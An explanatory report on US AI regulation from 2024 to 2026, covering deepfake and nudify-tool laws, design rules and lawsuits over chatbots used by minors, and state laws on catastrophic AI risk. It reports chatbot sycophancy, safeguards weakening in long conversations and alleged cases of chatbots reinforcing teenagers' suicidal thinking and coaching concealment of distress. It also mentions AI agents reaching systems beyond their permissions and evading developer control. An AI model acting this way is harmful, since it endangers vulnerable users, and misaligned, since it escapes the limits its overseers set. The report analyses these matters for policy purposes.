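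The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026 and sent it to the full Senate. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA gathered more than 16,000 signatures for it, and YouTube and TikTok support it, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was negotiating with the White House that month to put it in a larger package that would also override some state laws. Its passage may therefore depend on a largely separate dispute over those state laws.

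It is modeled on Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which created a similar right at state level. Both measures also protect record labels that have contracts with artists. This makes sense for a singer whose label polices imitations, but a teenager with no career to protect would benefit mainly from the removal procedure.

### Impersonation and provenance labels

A candidate could use the NO FAKES right against a video that shows them saying things they never said, unless one of the bill's exceptions for speech applied. The right would belong to the person copied, so it would not help a voter who believed the video or a grandparent tricked by a cloned voice into sending money. In March the White House asked Congress, in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), to strengthen law enforcement against AI impersonation scams. In September the FTC invited comments on updating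 its rule against government and business impersonation to address platforms' role in scams.

Another possible remedy is provenance labels, which are marks or data attached to a file that show where it came from and whether AI made or changed it. Labels work best against deception, because a voter who knows that a video is fake can discount it. They do much less for the victim of a sexual fake, who is humiliated even if every viewer knows the image is false. The DEFIANCE Act reflects this difference, since labelling an image as fake would not protect its maker from a lawsuit. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not require labels. A labelling duty would also work only if people who make fakes were honest or used tools whose labels they could not remove.

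### State laws and the ban on nudify tools

State laws on intimate images differ in whether they mention fakes. New York's law expressly covers digitally created or altered images. For other uses of a voice or face, people rely on state privacy laws and rights of publicity, which let them control the commercial use of their identity. Many states also regulate deceptive fakes of election candidates.

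Minnesota went further in 2026 and banned the tools. Its law prohibits websites and software developers from using AI to create fake nude images of identifiable people, and bans advertising for such products. The state can seek up to $500,000 in civil penalties, and victims can sue for damages, according to CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit*. The bill passed the state Senate unanimously and the House with one dissenting vote. Unlike the federal statute, it applies before there is an image to take down and places the burden on the company instead of the victim.

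xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it was an overbroad ban on speech and on "the tools of visual expression". The company said it already prohibited users from making sexual images of people without consent and had sued some who evaded its technical blocks, according to FOX 9's *Minnesota's AI nudification ban remains in effect after legal challenge from xAI*. Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law on 31 July and again on 4 September.

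The rulings favored the state but did not settle whether the ban is constitutional, and xAI has appealed. Frank relied mainly on the company's failure to show irreparable harm and on its delay, since it had waited almost three months after the governor signed the law, according to AI Challenge Watch's case page, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. He also gave weight to the public interest in the law.

Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, supported the company's lawsuit while condemning nudify apps and the use of Grok to undress people. He called the Minnesota law "ridiculously overbroad" and pretty clearly unconstitutional. The problem with any ban on tools is that it applies before anyone has published an image or harmed someone with it. Under a law on publication, a court can consider consent, intent and public concern in each case, but a developer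 cannot easily do this for every request. The White House framework could separately threaten the ban, because it would stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models.

### Wrongful removal and satire

The First Amendment limits how governments can regulate speech, including pictures. Because the TAKE IT DOWN Act singles out sexual content, a court might apply strict scrutiny, which would require the government to show that the law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. The Act's criminal provisions have a good chance of surviving. The highest courts of Illinois, Indiana, Minnesota, Nebraska, Texas and Vermont have upheld state laws against nonconsensual pornography, and most of them applied strict scrutiny, according to the Congressional Research Service. Like those laws, the federal provisions have demanding rules on intent and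 an exception for matters of public concern.

Those rulings are a weaker guide to the removal duty, because the state laws had no such duty. Platforms risk a penalty for leaving up an unlawful image but are generally safe from lawsuits if they remove a lawful one in good faith. The Act sets no penalty for a false request and gives the person who posted the image no way to appeal. Someone could, for example, pose as an adult performer and get the performer's lawful work removed. The law firm ZwillGen says that perhaps the Act's most significant unanswered question is what review a platform must carry out before removing an image.

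Supporters can reply that the Act covers a narrow class of images and that each request needs a signature and a statement of good faith. The immunity also applies only where the facts make it apparent that publication was unlawful. These points are persuasive for the student's fake, which has no value to anyone else and does more damage each hour it stays up. They are weaker for real images of adults, because a moderator may be unable to tell who consented. Congress could reduce the problem by adding a counter-notice for disputed images of adults while keeping the 48-hour deadline.

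The NO FAKES Act has such a counter-notice but covers far more speech. Its exceptions for parody, news and documentaries did not satisfy every senator on the committee. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, raised the need to protect political satire, and Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, wanted duties better matched to different kinds of service. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, argued that the penalties would lead platforms to remove lawful material and that creators would find the counter-notice unworkable. The 14-day wait supports part of that complaint, because if a platform took down a parody of a candidate ten days before an election, the parody could stay offline until after the vote.

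The TAKE IT DOWN Act's criminal provisions pose less of a risk to satirists. A crude or obviously fake picture of a politician is not a digital forgery under the Act, because a reasonable viewer could tell it from a real one. The outcome is less certain for a realistic sexual fake that makes a political point. Prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that what it depicts is not a matter of public concern.

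## Design rules for chatbots used by minors, 2024 to 2026

The October demand for design that "helps and protects people" concerns how a product affects its users. Chatbots became the main test of that idea after several families accused AI companies of contributing to their children's suicides. In the best-known cases, the parents had been unaware of their children's conversations with the chatbots.

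### The features in dispute

Companies can make a chatbot seem like a person by giving it a name and a fixed personality, or by having it express affection or claim feelings of its own. According to PerezUribe Guinassi, in *NC lawmakers urged to hold AI chatbot companies accountable*, Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance described such features to North Carolina's Child Fatality Task Force, a state commission that studies the causes of child deaths. His examples were claims of sentience, simulated friendship or romance, and nudges to come back for companionship. Critics fear that a teenager who believes a chatbot cares about them will confide in it instead of in people who could help.

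Chatbots can learn to flatter users, which researchers call sycophancy, without anyone intending it. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. This training makes a chatbot more likely to agree even when the user is wrong, which is a nuisance when a student wants help with an essay but dangerous when a teenager writes that their family would be better off without them.

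Notifications and rewards for frequent use came to chatbots from social media. The objection in both cases is that they bring back users who have no reason of their own to return.

Memory, which lets a chatbot store details from earlier conversations and use them in later ones, is harder to judge. In August 2026 Senator Ted Cruz and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, disagreed over how long companies should keep memories from children's conversations, Liu reported in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (2026). Cruz wanted parents to be able to choose a longer period, since memory makes a chatbot more useful for learning a language. Cantwell said that unlimited memory posed risks to children. Both had a point, because a chatbot that remembers a pupil's mistakes can tutor better, but one that remembers the pupil's insecurities is harder to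 give up as a companion.

Safeguards may also weaken as a conversation gets longer. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) calls this "chatbot drift" and gives it as a reason to limit both time and memory. A model bases each reply on the conversation so far. After hours of role play or talk of despair, that material makes up most of the model's input and can outweigh its training to send people in crisis to a helpline.

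Some of these features would also be easier for a regulator to check than others. A company can switch off notifications with one setting, and anyone can see whether it has done so. Sycophancy and drift are matters of degree, so a rule against them would need tests, including some that run for hours.

### Evidence of use and evidence of harm

Common Sense Media's figure of 72% includes both teenagers who tried an AI companion once and those who talk to one every night. *Gen(Z)AI Forum Report*, Case's account of a Canadian youth assembly, reports that more than half were regular users. Companions are therefore a normal part of teenage life, but the survey does not measure harm.

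Tobin told the task force that more than 25 deaths had been linked to AI chatbots. "Linked" here means that the person who died had talked to a chatbot in ways that relatives or lawyers consider relevant. When millions of teenagers use a product, some who die by suicide will have used it even if it played no part in their deaths. The count is therefore a poor estimate of how many deaths chatbots caused, though it is a good reason to investigate each case.

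Correlations are similarly weak evidence that chatbots cause harm. If teenagers who use companions heavily are lonelier, the companions may have made them lonely, lonely teenagers may seek out companions, or trouble at home may cause both. A Mondaq article calling for state laws cites rising rates of suicide, self-harm, depression and anxiety that correlate with screen time and social media use. That argument is weak for chatbots in particular because much of the research on screens and social media covers products that teenagers used before companion chatbots were common.

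A controlled trial could separate these explanations. Researchers would randomly assign some participants a chatbot with a feature such as memory or expressions of affection switched on, give the others the same chatbot with the feature off, and compare the groups after some weeks. Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups would be an effect of the feature. However, participants would still choose how long to chat, so a finding that the heaviest users ended up the loneliest would be only a correlation. Researchers also cannot ethically give children a version that they suspect encourages self-harm. Trials with adults avoid this problem, but their results may not hold for a 13-year-old.

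Scripted tests avoid putting children at risk by having a tester send messages that a teenager in distress might write and score the replies. NDTV's *13-Year-Old Used School Laptop To Plan Suicide With Google Gemini, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) reports that KORA, an independent research group, found that Google's Gemini 3 Flash responded appropriately in only 7% of scenarios about teenage mental health crises. The model also scored 33% lower on youth safety than its predecessor. Lawyers suing Google chose these figures for their complaint, and the 7% depends on what KORA counts as appropriate. The test does not measure how often real teenagers receive bad replies. The comparison between versions still suggests that a newer model can be less safe for teenagers than the one it replaces.

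Companies' own records can show what their systems detected. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, some with more than 90% confidence, but that ChatGPT never ended a session or alerted them. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026) gives both figures. If both are true, the detection worked in this case but the response failed. The figures cannot establish whether a different response would have saved him.

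Case describes a forum in November 2025 at which 100 Canadians aged 17 to 23 discussed chatbots over three days. Their main concerns were emotional dependence that deepens isolation, loss of critical thinking, and exposure to harmful content. They found some uses helpful but largely considered chatbots addictive, intrusive and harmful, and they called for mandatory design rules. Three invited experts had spoken to them before they deliberated, including one who described the American lawsuits over teenagers' suicides, so their informed conclusions may differ from what a random sample would have said. Most of the age range was also above 18.

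Both sides are more confident about whether chatbots benefit minors than the evidence warrants. Even the sponsors of the CHATBOT Act, a Senate bill on parental controls, say that chatbots can support learning, research and creativity. Teenagers who turn to chatbots for emotional support presumably get some benefit from it, although Common Sense Media's survey cannot show whether it helps them in the long run. The U.S. House of Representatives seems to have recognised this gap in the evidence, since its main child-safety bill, *H.R. 7757* (2026), would order a study of chatbots and minors' mental health.

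The evidence therefore supports requiring chatbots to respond better in a crisis more strongly than it supports forbidding a friendly tone or a long memory. Failures in a crisis appear in test results and court filings, and a rule requiring a better response would have little downside for other users. The case for forbidding a friendly tone or a long memory rests more on a plausible account of how dependence develops.

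### Families' lawsuits

Megan Garcia brought the first American wrongful-death suit against an AI company over a child's suicide. Her son Sewell was 14 when he died in 2024. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, she alleged that he had spent his last months in a virtual romantic and sexual relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. She later told a Senate subcommittee she had thought he was using "something like a video game".

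A federal court in Florida denied the companies' motion to dismiss the case. That ruling decided only that the case could continue, so Mondaq overstates it by saying the court ruled that the First Amendment does not protect AI-generated language. In January 2026, Garcia agreed to settle with Character Technologies and Google before trial, so the case produced no finding on whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death and did not settle the free speech question.

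Other families have made similar allegations. The parents of Juliana Peralta, 13, say that a Character.AI chatbot called "Hero" used role play and affirmation to draw her away from her family, and that she died less than three months after opening her account. The family of Amaurie Lacey, 17, alleges that ChatGPT discussed suicide with him at length and reinforced his thinking.

Parents in North Carolina sued Google on 2 November 2026 in a case about a child who survived, called Emma in the complaint. The complaint says she began using Google's AI for schoolwork on a school-issued Chromebook in autumn 2025, when she was a "happy 13-year-old girl" with no history of mental illness. By December she was writing about anxiety and depression. The complaint alleges that, over thousands of messages, the AI told her she had serious psychological disorders, coached her to hide her distress and helped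 her plan her own funeral. Yildirim, in *Lawsuit Claims Student’s Google AI Use Turned Into ‘Life-Threatening Obsession’*, also reports an allegation that she asked the AI how to stop her "addiction" to asking it questions.

On 17 March the school's monitoring software flagged a document titled "Funeral". NDTV reports that the alert went to a counsellor who had left nine months earlier but passed it on. Emma's parents then intervened. Google says it is reviewing the claims. It also says it worked with medical professionals on its safeguards and that Search shows hotline information when someone may be in crisis.

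Emma's school had blocked the Gemini app, but she reached the model through AI features in Google Search, according to AFP's *Google sued after 13-year-old allegedly used AI search to plan suicide, funeral* (2026). A law that covers only companion apps might not cover this case, because a search engine is not sold as a companion. The problem was not that she lied about her age, since Google could tell that a school had issued the account.

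### The suit by eight attorneys general

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe for young people while designing it to be agreeable and engaging in ways that reinforce dangerous beliefs. In a press release quoted by RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026), Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, accuses the company of building in "a trained tendency toward agreement" that overwhelms its safeguards.

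The states rely mainly on consumer-protection law. A family suing over a death has to prove that the product helped cause it, but a state suing over misleading claims can compare what the company told the public with what it knew, which avoids the hardest question about cause. Hashim and Irwin trace the approach to New Mexico's case against Meta, in which a jury awarded the state $375 million in 2026. The attorneys general also allege that OpenAI created a public nuisance, which again raises the question of cause.

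They want courts to order changes in how ChatGPT treats young users, and they seek penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI made from young people who were harmed, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Another demand, which has little to do with children, would restrict OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless the company can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

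No court has yet ruled on the allegations. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded that no system is perfect and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and age-specific protections. Some of the conduct in the complaints may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* reports that Common Sense Media has questioned whether those protections work as intended.

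### What companies changed on their own

Character.AI went furthest. A company spokesperson told Tulfo and Liu that it removed open-ended chat for users under 18 in 2025. The change shows that a company whose whole business is companionship can withdraw the riskiest feature from minors before a law requires it, although Garcia had already sued.

Google announced a narrower change in the week of Emma's lawsuit, saying it would turn off Gemini by default for student accounts. The change did not cover the AI features in Search, which Emma had used. NDTV reports that schools still have to accept features such as AI summaries if they want to keep Google Search. The campaign group Fairplay accused Google of forcing schools to choose between its AI and its search engine. The family's lawyer, Andrew Liddell, advised schools to turn Search off.

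A company can reverse a voluntary change as easily as it made it, and its competitors do not have to follow. That is the usual argument for a law, and legislators have proposed several kinds.

### Five legal models

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act, the bill to bar minors from AI companions, on 30 April 2026, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Mondaq dates the vote to May, probably because the committee formally reported the bill to the full Senate on 11 May, according to the U.S. Senate's record.

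| Measure | Who is covered | Main bans and duties | Who enforces it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 (California) | Operators of companion chatbots, with extra duties towards minors | Must disclose that the chatbot is not human, respond to signs of suicidal thinking and filter sexually explicit content for minors | People injured by a violation can sue | In force since 1 January 2026 |
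| GUARD Act (Senate) | Anyone offering a chatbot to the public; the age limit applies to AI companions | Bars under-18s from AI companions; makes it a crime knowingly or recklessly to offer a chatbot that engages minors in sexual conduct or solicits suicide, self-harm or violence | U.S. attorney general; state attorneys general can seek court orders | Approved 22–0 in committee on 30 April 2026; not law |
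| KIDS Act (House) | Chatbot providers that know, or should have known, that a user is a minor | Chatbots may not pose as licensed professionals; must disclose that they are AI, give crisis resources and suggest a break after three continuous hours | FTC and state attorneys general | Passed the House 267–117 on 29 June 2026; not law |
| CHATBOT Act (Senate) | Chatbot services with users under 18 | Parent-managed accounts for under-13s, parental consent for ages 13 to 17, most protective settings by default | FTC and state attorneys general; the April version also allowed private suits | Approved in committee on 5 August 2026; not law |
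| Young People's Alliance bill (North Carolina) | Chatbots that young people use | Restricts human-like features to adults | State attorney general, up to $7,500 per intentional violation; families, $750 per user | State task force endorsed the effort in November 2026; not law |

The KIDS Act covers much more than chatbots, and the law firm Pillsbury (2026) details the act's chatbot provisions. All three federal bills contain clauses meant to preserve stronger state laws. Both chambers considered bills on minors online in 2026 but enacted none, according to National Law Review's *Making Sense of the Major Changes for Minors Online* (2026). Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January.

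Youth groups favour different models. Encode supports the CHATBOT Act, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*, while the Young People's Alliance wants to keep human-like features for adults. A legislature could adopt both approaches, but the bills reflect a disagreement over whether to keep minors away from risky products, give control to their parents, or make companies change the products.

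### Barring minors from companions

The case for a ban is that nobody knows how to make a simulated romance safe for a 13-year-old, and that a child loses little by going without one. A ban depends on telling companions apart from other chatbots. The U.S. Senate bill *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026) defines a companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user. The chatbot must also do at least one of two things: (1) show persistent affection or engage with the user's emotional disclosures, or (2) keep up a persona and present itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.

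Character.AI plainly fits the definition. A general assistant such as ChatGPT might also fit if it consoles a teenager after a break-up, since that involves an emotional disclosure. Techdirt's *Congress Narrowed The GUARD Act, But Serious Problems Remain* (2026) argues that the definition could even cover customer-service bots that respond to a caller's frustration. Most of those bots would be exempt, because the bill excludes chatbots that give limited replies and cannot discuss anything beyond a narrow purpose. The objection is stronger for general assistants. With penalties of up to $250,000 per violation, a cautious company might shut minors out of a homework helper in case a court later called it a companion. Aden Hizkias of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, similarly said that the bill's definition of a chatbot could cut children off from tutors and language-learning tools.

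The ban also requires age assurance, and most of the people checked would be adults. The act would take effect 180 days after it became law, and on that day companies would have to freeze every existing companion account. To regain access, users would have to prove they were adults by using a government ID, age information from a bank, device or app-store account that had been checked against ID, or another commercially reasonable method. Typing a birth date would not be enough. Companies would repeat the check periodically.

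A leak from such a system could be unusually damaging, because it might connect a person's name with intimate conversations. The bill limits companies to the data they need, requires them to encrypt it and forbids them to sell or share it. A company could also hire a third party to do the checks, so that the chatbot service need not hold the documents itself. Senator Alex Padilla voted for the bill but had "questions and concerns" about data security, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026). Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* objects to identity checks on every American chatbot user. That description fits the earlier draft, but the committee's amendment limited the checks to companion chatbots.

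Estimating ages from behaviour would spare most adults from showing documents, but it makes mistakes. If a service had 10 million adult users and its software wrongly flagged 3% of them as minors, the service would have to ask 300,000 adults for proof of age. The software would also miss some teenagers who write like adults.

A ban also removes whatever help the chatbot gave. A teenager who has told no one else about suicidal thoughts may tell a chatbot, and a well-designed one could put them in touch with a person. Under a ban, that teenager might turn to a worse tool, as the teenagers in Fischer and colleagues' study expected, or to a friend or counsellor. The evidence does not show which happens more often, which is one of the strongest reasons for testing a ban in a few states before imposing it nationwide.

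The Young People's Alliance proposal reduces some of these drawbacks by restricting features instead of whole products. A 15-year-old could still ask a chatbot about chemistry or a quarrel with a friend, but the chatbot could not claim to love them. The company would still need to know who was an adult, but if it made the version without human-like features the default, it would need to check only the adults who wanted those features.

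### Putting parents in charge

The CHATBOT Act would let minors use chatbots under parental controls. The version Cruz and three colleagues introduced in April, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4407* (2026), would require family accounts for children and verifiable parental consent for teenagers. Through a family account, parents could limit a child's time on the chatbot and the chatbot's memory, turn off notifications and rewards, and block payments. The most protective settings would be the default.

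This model avoids mandatory age checks, which the bill expressly says it does not require. Like OpenAI's existing parental controls, it therefore largely misses children who enter a false birth date. Nhando says this is how minors allegedly got access in several of the lawsuits. The model also relies heavily on parents. Emma's parents say they did not know she had access to any chatbot, and the account she used belonged to her school.

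Parental control can also deter the teenagers who most need help from seeking it. A teenager who is afraid of a parent, or ashamed, may stop confiding in a chatbot if the parent can see the account, and may have nobody else to tell. Most parents of a suicidal child, however, would want to know at once. In May Nhando criticised both Senate bills for requiring nothing of companies when a user is in crisis. By August the CHATBOT Act had changed, and Cruz said it would make companies refer suicidal minors to crisis resources and notify the parent if the minor was connected to a family account. A company could reduce the risk of deterring teenagers by letting them name another trusted adult.

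Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* argues that the bill would lead companies to collect more sensitive data and would lock them into a design chosen by the government. The first point is right to the extent that a company must establish that the person giving consent is an adult and the child's parent. But fewer adults would have to identify themselves than under the GUARD Act, because adults using a chatbot for themselves would not need to.

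### Changing the product

Design rules can protect adults as well as users whose age a company has misjudged. If safeguards weaken in long conversations, this affects users of any age. Some of the allegations against OpenAI concern adults, including Zane Shamblin, who was 23 when he died by suicide in 2025.

Banning some features for adults, however, is hard to justify. Jim Burgin, a Republican state senator on North Carolina's task force, told his colleagues that companies were developing chatbots to keep elderly people company and remind them to take their medicine. Banning simulated friendship for everyone would end that business and override the choices of adults who know they are talking to a chatbot. A sensible approach would require crisis safeguards and honest disclosure for all users, but restrict simulated affection only when the user is a minor.

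SB 243 comes close to this division, and the California law of September 2026 on audits and parental controls builds on it. The KIDS Act limits its chatbot duties to minors but relies on what a provider "should have known" about a user's age. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) explains that a court would probably ask what a reasonably diligent company would have learned. For example, a provider could not ignore a user's repeated mentions of eighth-grade homework, even if the account gives an adult's birth date. Some companies may respond by checking ages anyway, while others could avoid the question by giving every user the same protections.

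The U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) would require safe design features in chatbots available to minors. It would limit manipulative design, ban advertising to minors through chatbots and restrict the use of their data to train models. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on 5 August but removed its private right of action, according to *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), a statement from EPIC, a privacy group that supports the bill.

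A duty of care, the legal obligation to act reasonably to avoid harming others, covers features invented after the law is written, so it does not go out of date as a list of banned features does. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, which concerns social media, games, messaging and video services more than chatbots, would require "reasonable care" in creating any design feature, to prevent and reduce certain harms to minors. If a company knew from its own tests that a feature kept distressed teenagers talking for hours, a court could ask why the company launched it. The House removed this duty from its version and requires "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" instead. A company might satisfy that wording with good documents even if its product were bad for minors.

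A duty of care creates uncertainty, including about what chatbots may say. David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the Senate bill "a dangerous assault on free speech" because it would let the government treat protected content as dangerous to minors. The risk to speech is real for conversations about suicide, eating disorders or sexuality, because a company worried about lawsuits might stop its chatbot from discussing them at all. A legislature could reduce this risk by tying the duty to features such as notifications, memory and claims of sentience, and by protecting companies that give accurate information and refer users to help.

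Courts have not settled how far such rules can go. The Congressional Research Service explains that a content-neutral rule may face a more lenient test than strict scrutiny, and that courts have found that some limits on design do not restrict speech at all. A mandatory break after three hours is therefore easier to defend in court than a ban on a chatbot saying "I love you", which regulates particular words. The Supreme Court has upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic sites, but some courts have applied strict scrutiny to wider restrictions on minors. On 4 November 2026, Google, TikTok and Meta each sued to block California's law against addictive features for users under 16, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Their cases may decide how much of the design approach courts will allow.

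The Kids Online Safety Act first stalled for political reasons. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked a request to pass it by unanimous consent on 30 September. On 3 November, 45 state and territorial attorneys general urged Congress to adopt the Senate version, according to Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*.

### The endorsement in North Carolina

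In 2025 North Carolina's task force voted only to keep studying chatbots. On 10 November 2026, after Tobin's presentation, it endorsed the efforts of the Young People's Alliance and called for a law that would restrict human-like features to adults, cover the chatbots young people use most, and give families real recourse through financial penalties, a duty of care or both.

The part about the most-used chatbots responds to an industry tactic. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that Google has helped write state chatbot laws while seeking exemptions for some of its products. A law limited to dedicated companion apps would leave out the general assistants and search tools that teenagers already have on their phones and school laptops.

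Members of the task force argued most about money. Sydney Batch, the Democratic leader in the state senate, said that for a company worth billions or trillions "a $750 fine is absolutely nothing". Tobin replied that the alliance's bill sets no cap on total damages, so a class action could become expensive. If 100,000 young users joined one, damages of $750 each would total $75 million. A single family would have far less power, since $750 would not pay for a lawyer. Tobin said he was open to higher penalties. Burgin plans to reintroduce a separate bill, developed with university students, that would license chatbots and let people sue.

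## Preventing catastrophic risk, 2024 to 2026

Semafor's summary of the October demands lists preventing catastrophic risk first. The order may be the reporter's, but there is a good argument for it. Legislators can repair a bad rule on chatbots or fakes a few years later, but nobody can undo an accident or attack that kills thousands of people. Nor could a court put right harm of that kind by awarding money, as it can to a family after a chatbot contributes to a death.

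Young people would also live with the risk for longer. As an illustration, if the chance of an AI catastrophe were 0.5% every year, someone with 20 years left to live would face a total risk of about 10%, and someone with 60 years left would face about 26%.

### How AI could cause a catastrophe

American bills define catastrophe by its size and by the model's part in it. One example is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan developed from their June draft and introduced in July 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) puts the threshold at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have contributed materially in one of these ways:

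- it gave someone help, not otherwise publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carried out a cyberattack or did something that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- it evaded the control of its developer or user.

The words "single incident" exclude the deaths in the families' lawsuits against chatbot companies, however many there are, because each happened separately.

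Hacking is the route with the most evidence. AI agents have already broken into systems their developers never meant them to reach. Daniel Didech, a state representative who sponsored Illinois's law on frontier models, said attackers had also used AI against a municipal water utility (WTOP News, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). A large enough attack on hospitals or a power grid could kill 50 people, and the attacker could carry it out remotely.

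An attacker with instructions for a biological weapon must still obtain materials, grow or make the agent and avoid being harmed by it. A model could help by explaining why a step had failed, which once required an expert, but someone has to do the laboratory work. This route to harm is therefore less certain than hacking, though a successful attack could kill far more people.

For a loss of control to become a catastrophe, an AI system would have to pursue a harmful aim, escape, obtain computing power or money, and keep running while people tried to stop it. The incidents of 2026 are evidence about escape. Surviving a determined attempt at shutdown would probably be harder than escaping.

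Many of the warnings that year concerned recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement. It is mainly a reason to expect the other risks sooner. If each model helps to design the next, developers have less time to find its faults and may know less about how it works. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits, said oversight was already getting harder as models became more powerful, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

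Some of the starkest warnings come from people who build AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could "kill us all in a decade", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Stuart Russell, who signed *AI 2030*, told AP that AI companies' pursuit of superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence) was like Russian roulette.

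Such odds are informed guesses, because there have been no past catastrophes of this kind from which to derive them. Amodei's phrase covers bad outcomes other than mass death. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's guide to the new rules, also treats the likelihood and timing of the gravest risks as uncertain.

### The sceptics' case and the reply

On 14 September, President Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Suspicion of such calls is fair, since large companies can sometimes afford rules that would bankrupt smaller rivals. But the calls could also be evidence of sincere concern, because executives who only wanted to advertise their products would have little reason to ask for costly limits on them.

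Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio, argued for years that language models could not plan or understand the physical world well enough to threaten humanity. His claim about planning has held up poorly, since AP describes the frontier models of December 2026 as solving complex, multistep problems on their own.

Sceptics can make a better case without questioning anyone's motives or the models' abilities. The known incidents did limited damage, and the best-known one began in a test that pushed the model to attack. A system or its user could kill on a large scale only by getting past laboratories, suppliers and people who notice when something is wrong. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses. Delay also means that medicines arrive late and China gains ground. On this view, governments should protect hospitals and power grids,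 punish actual harm, and wait for better evidence before restricting models.

Protecting hospitals and power grids makes sense whether or not the sceptics are right. Waiting for evidence is harder to defend, because the first clear proof of a catastrophic risk could be the catastrophe itself. Waiting works when small harms come first, as they did with car crashes. Models are also improving so fast that limited damage in 2026 is a poor guide to what a model could do in 2028. The sceptics' argument is therefore much stronger against a long pause than against tests and incident reports, which cost far less and would produce the evidence the sceptics want.

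### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 1047 was the first of these bills to reach a governor. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that a model's size and cost were poor measures of danger, since a small model in a sensitive setting could be riskier than a large one doing simple tasks. He was right that these measures are crude, but that was as much a reason to extend the bill to more models as to veto it.

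A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the published plans but dropped the shutdown requirement, the audits and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. New York's legislature had passed a similar ban in its RAISE Act, but the final version followed California's approach. Illinois then brought back annual audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026.

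| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Those using more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Large developers, with the same revenue threshold | Those using more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue |
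| Definition of catastrophe | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same figures as SB 53 in the final version | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or property damage (probably over $1 billion) |
| Published safety plan | Yes, with redactions | Yes | Yes | Yes, reviewed annually |
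| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Outside audits | Annual | None | One, when a developer first qualifies | Annual |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training; 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million; $3 million for later violations | $1 million; $3 million for later violations |
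| Start date | Never took effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; most duties a year later |

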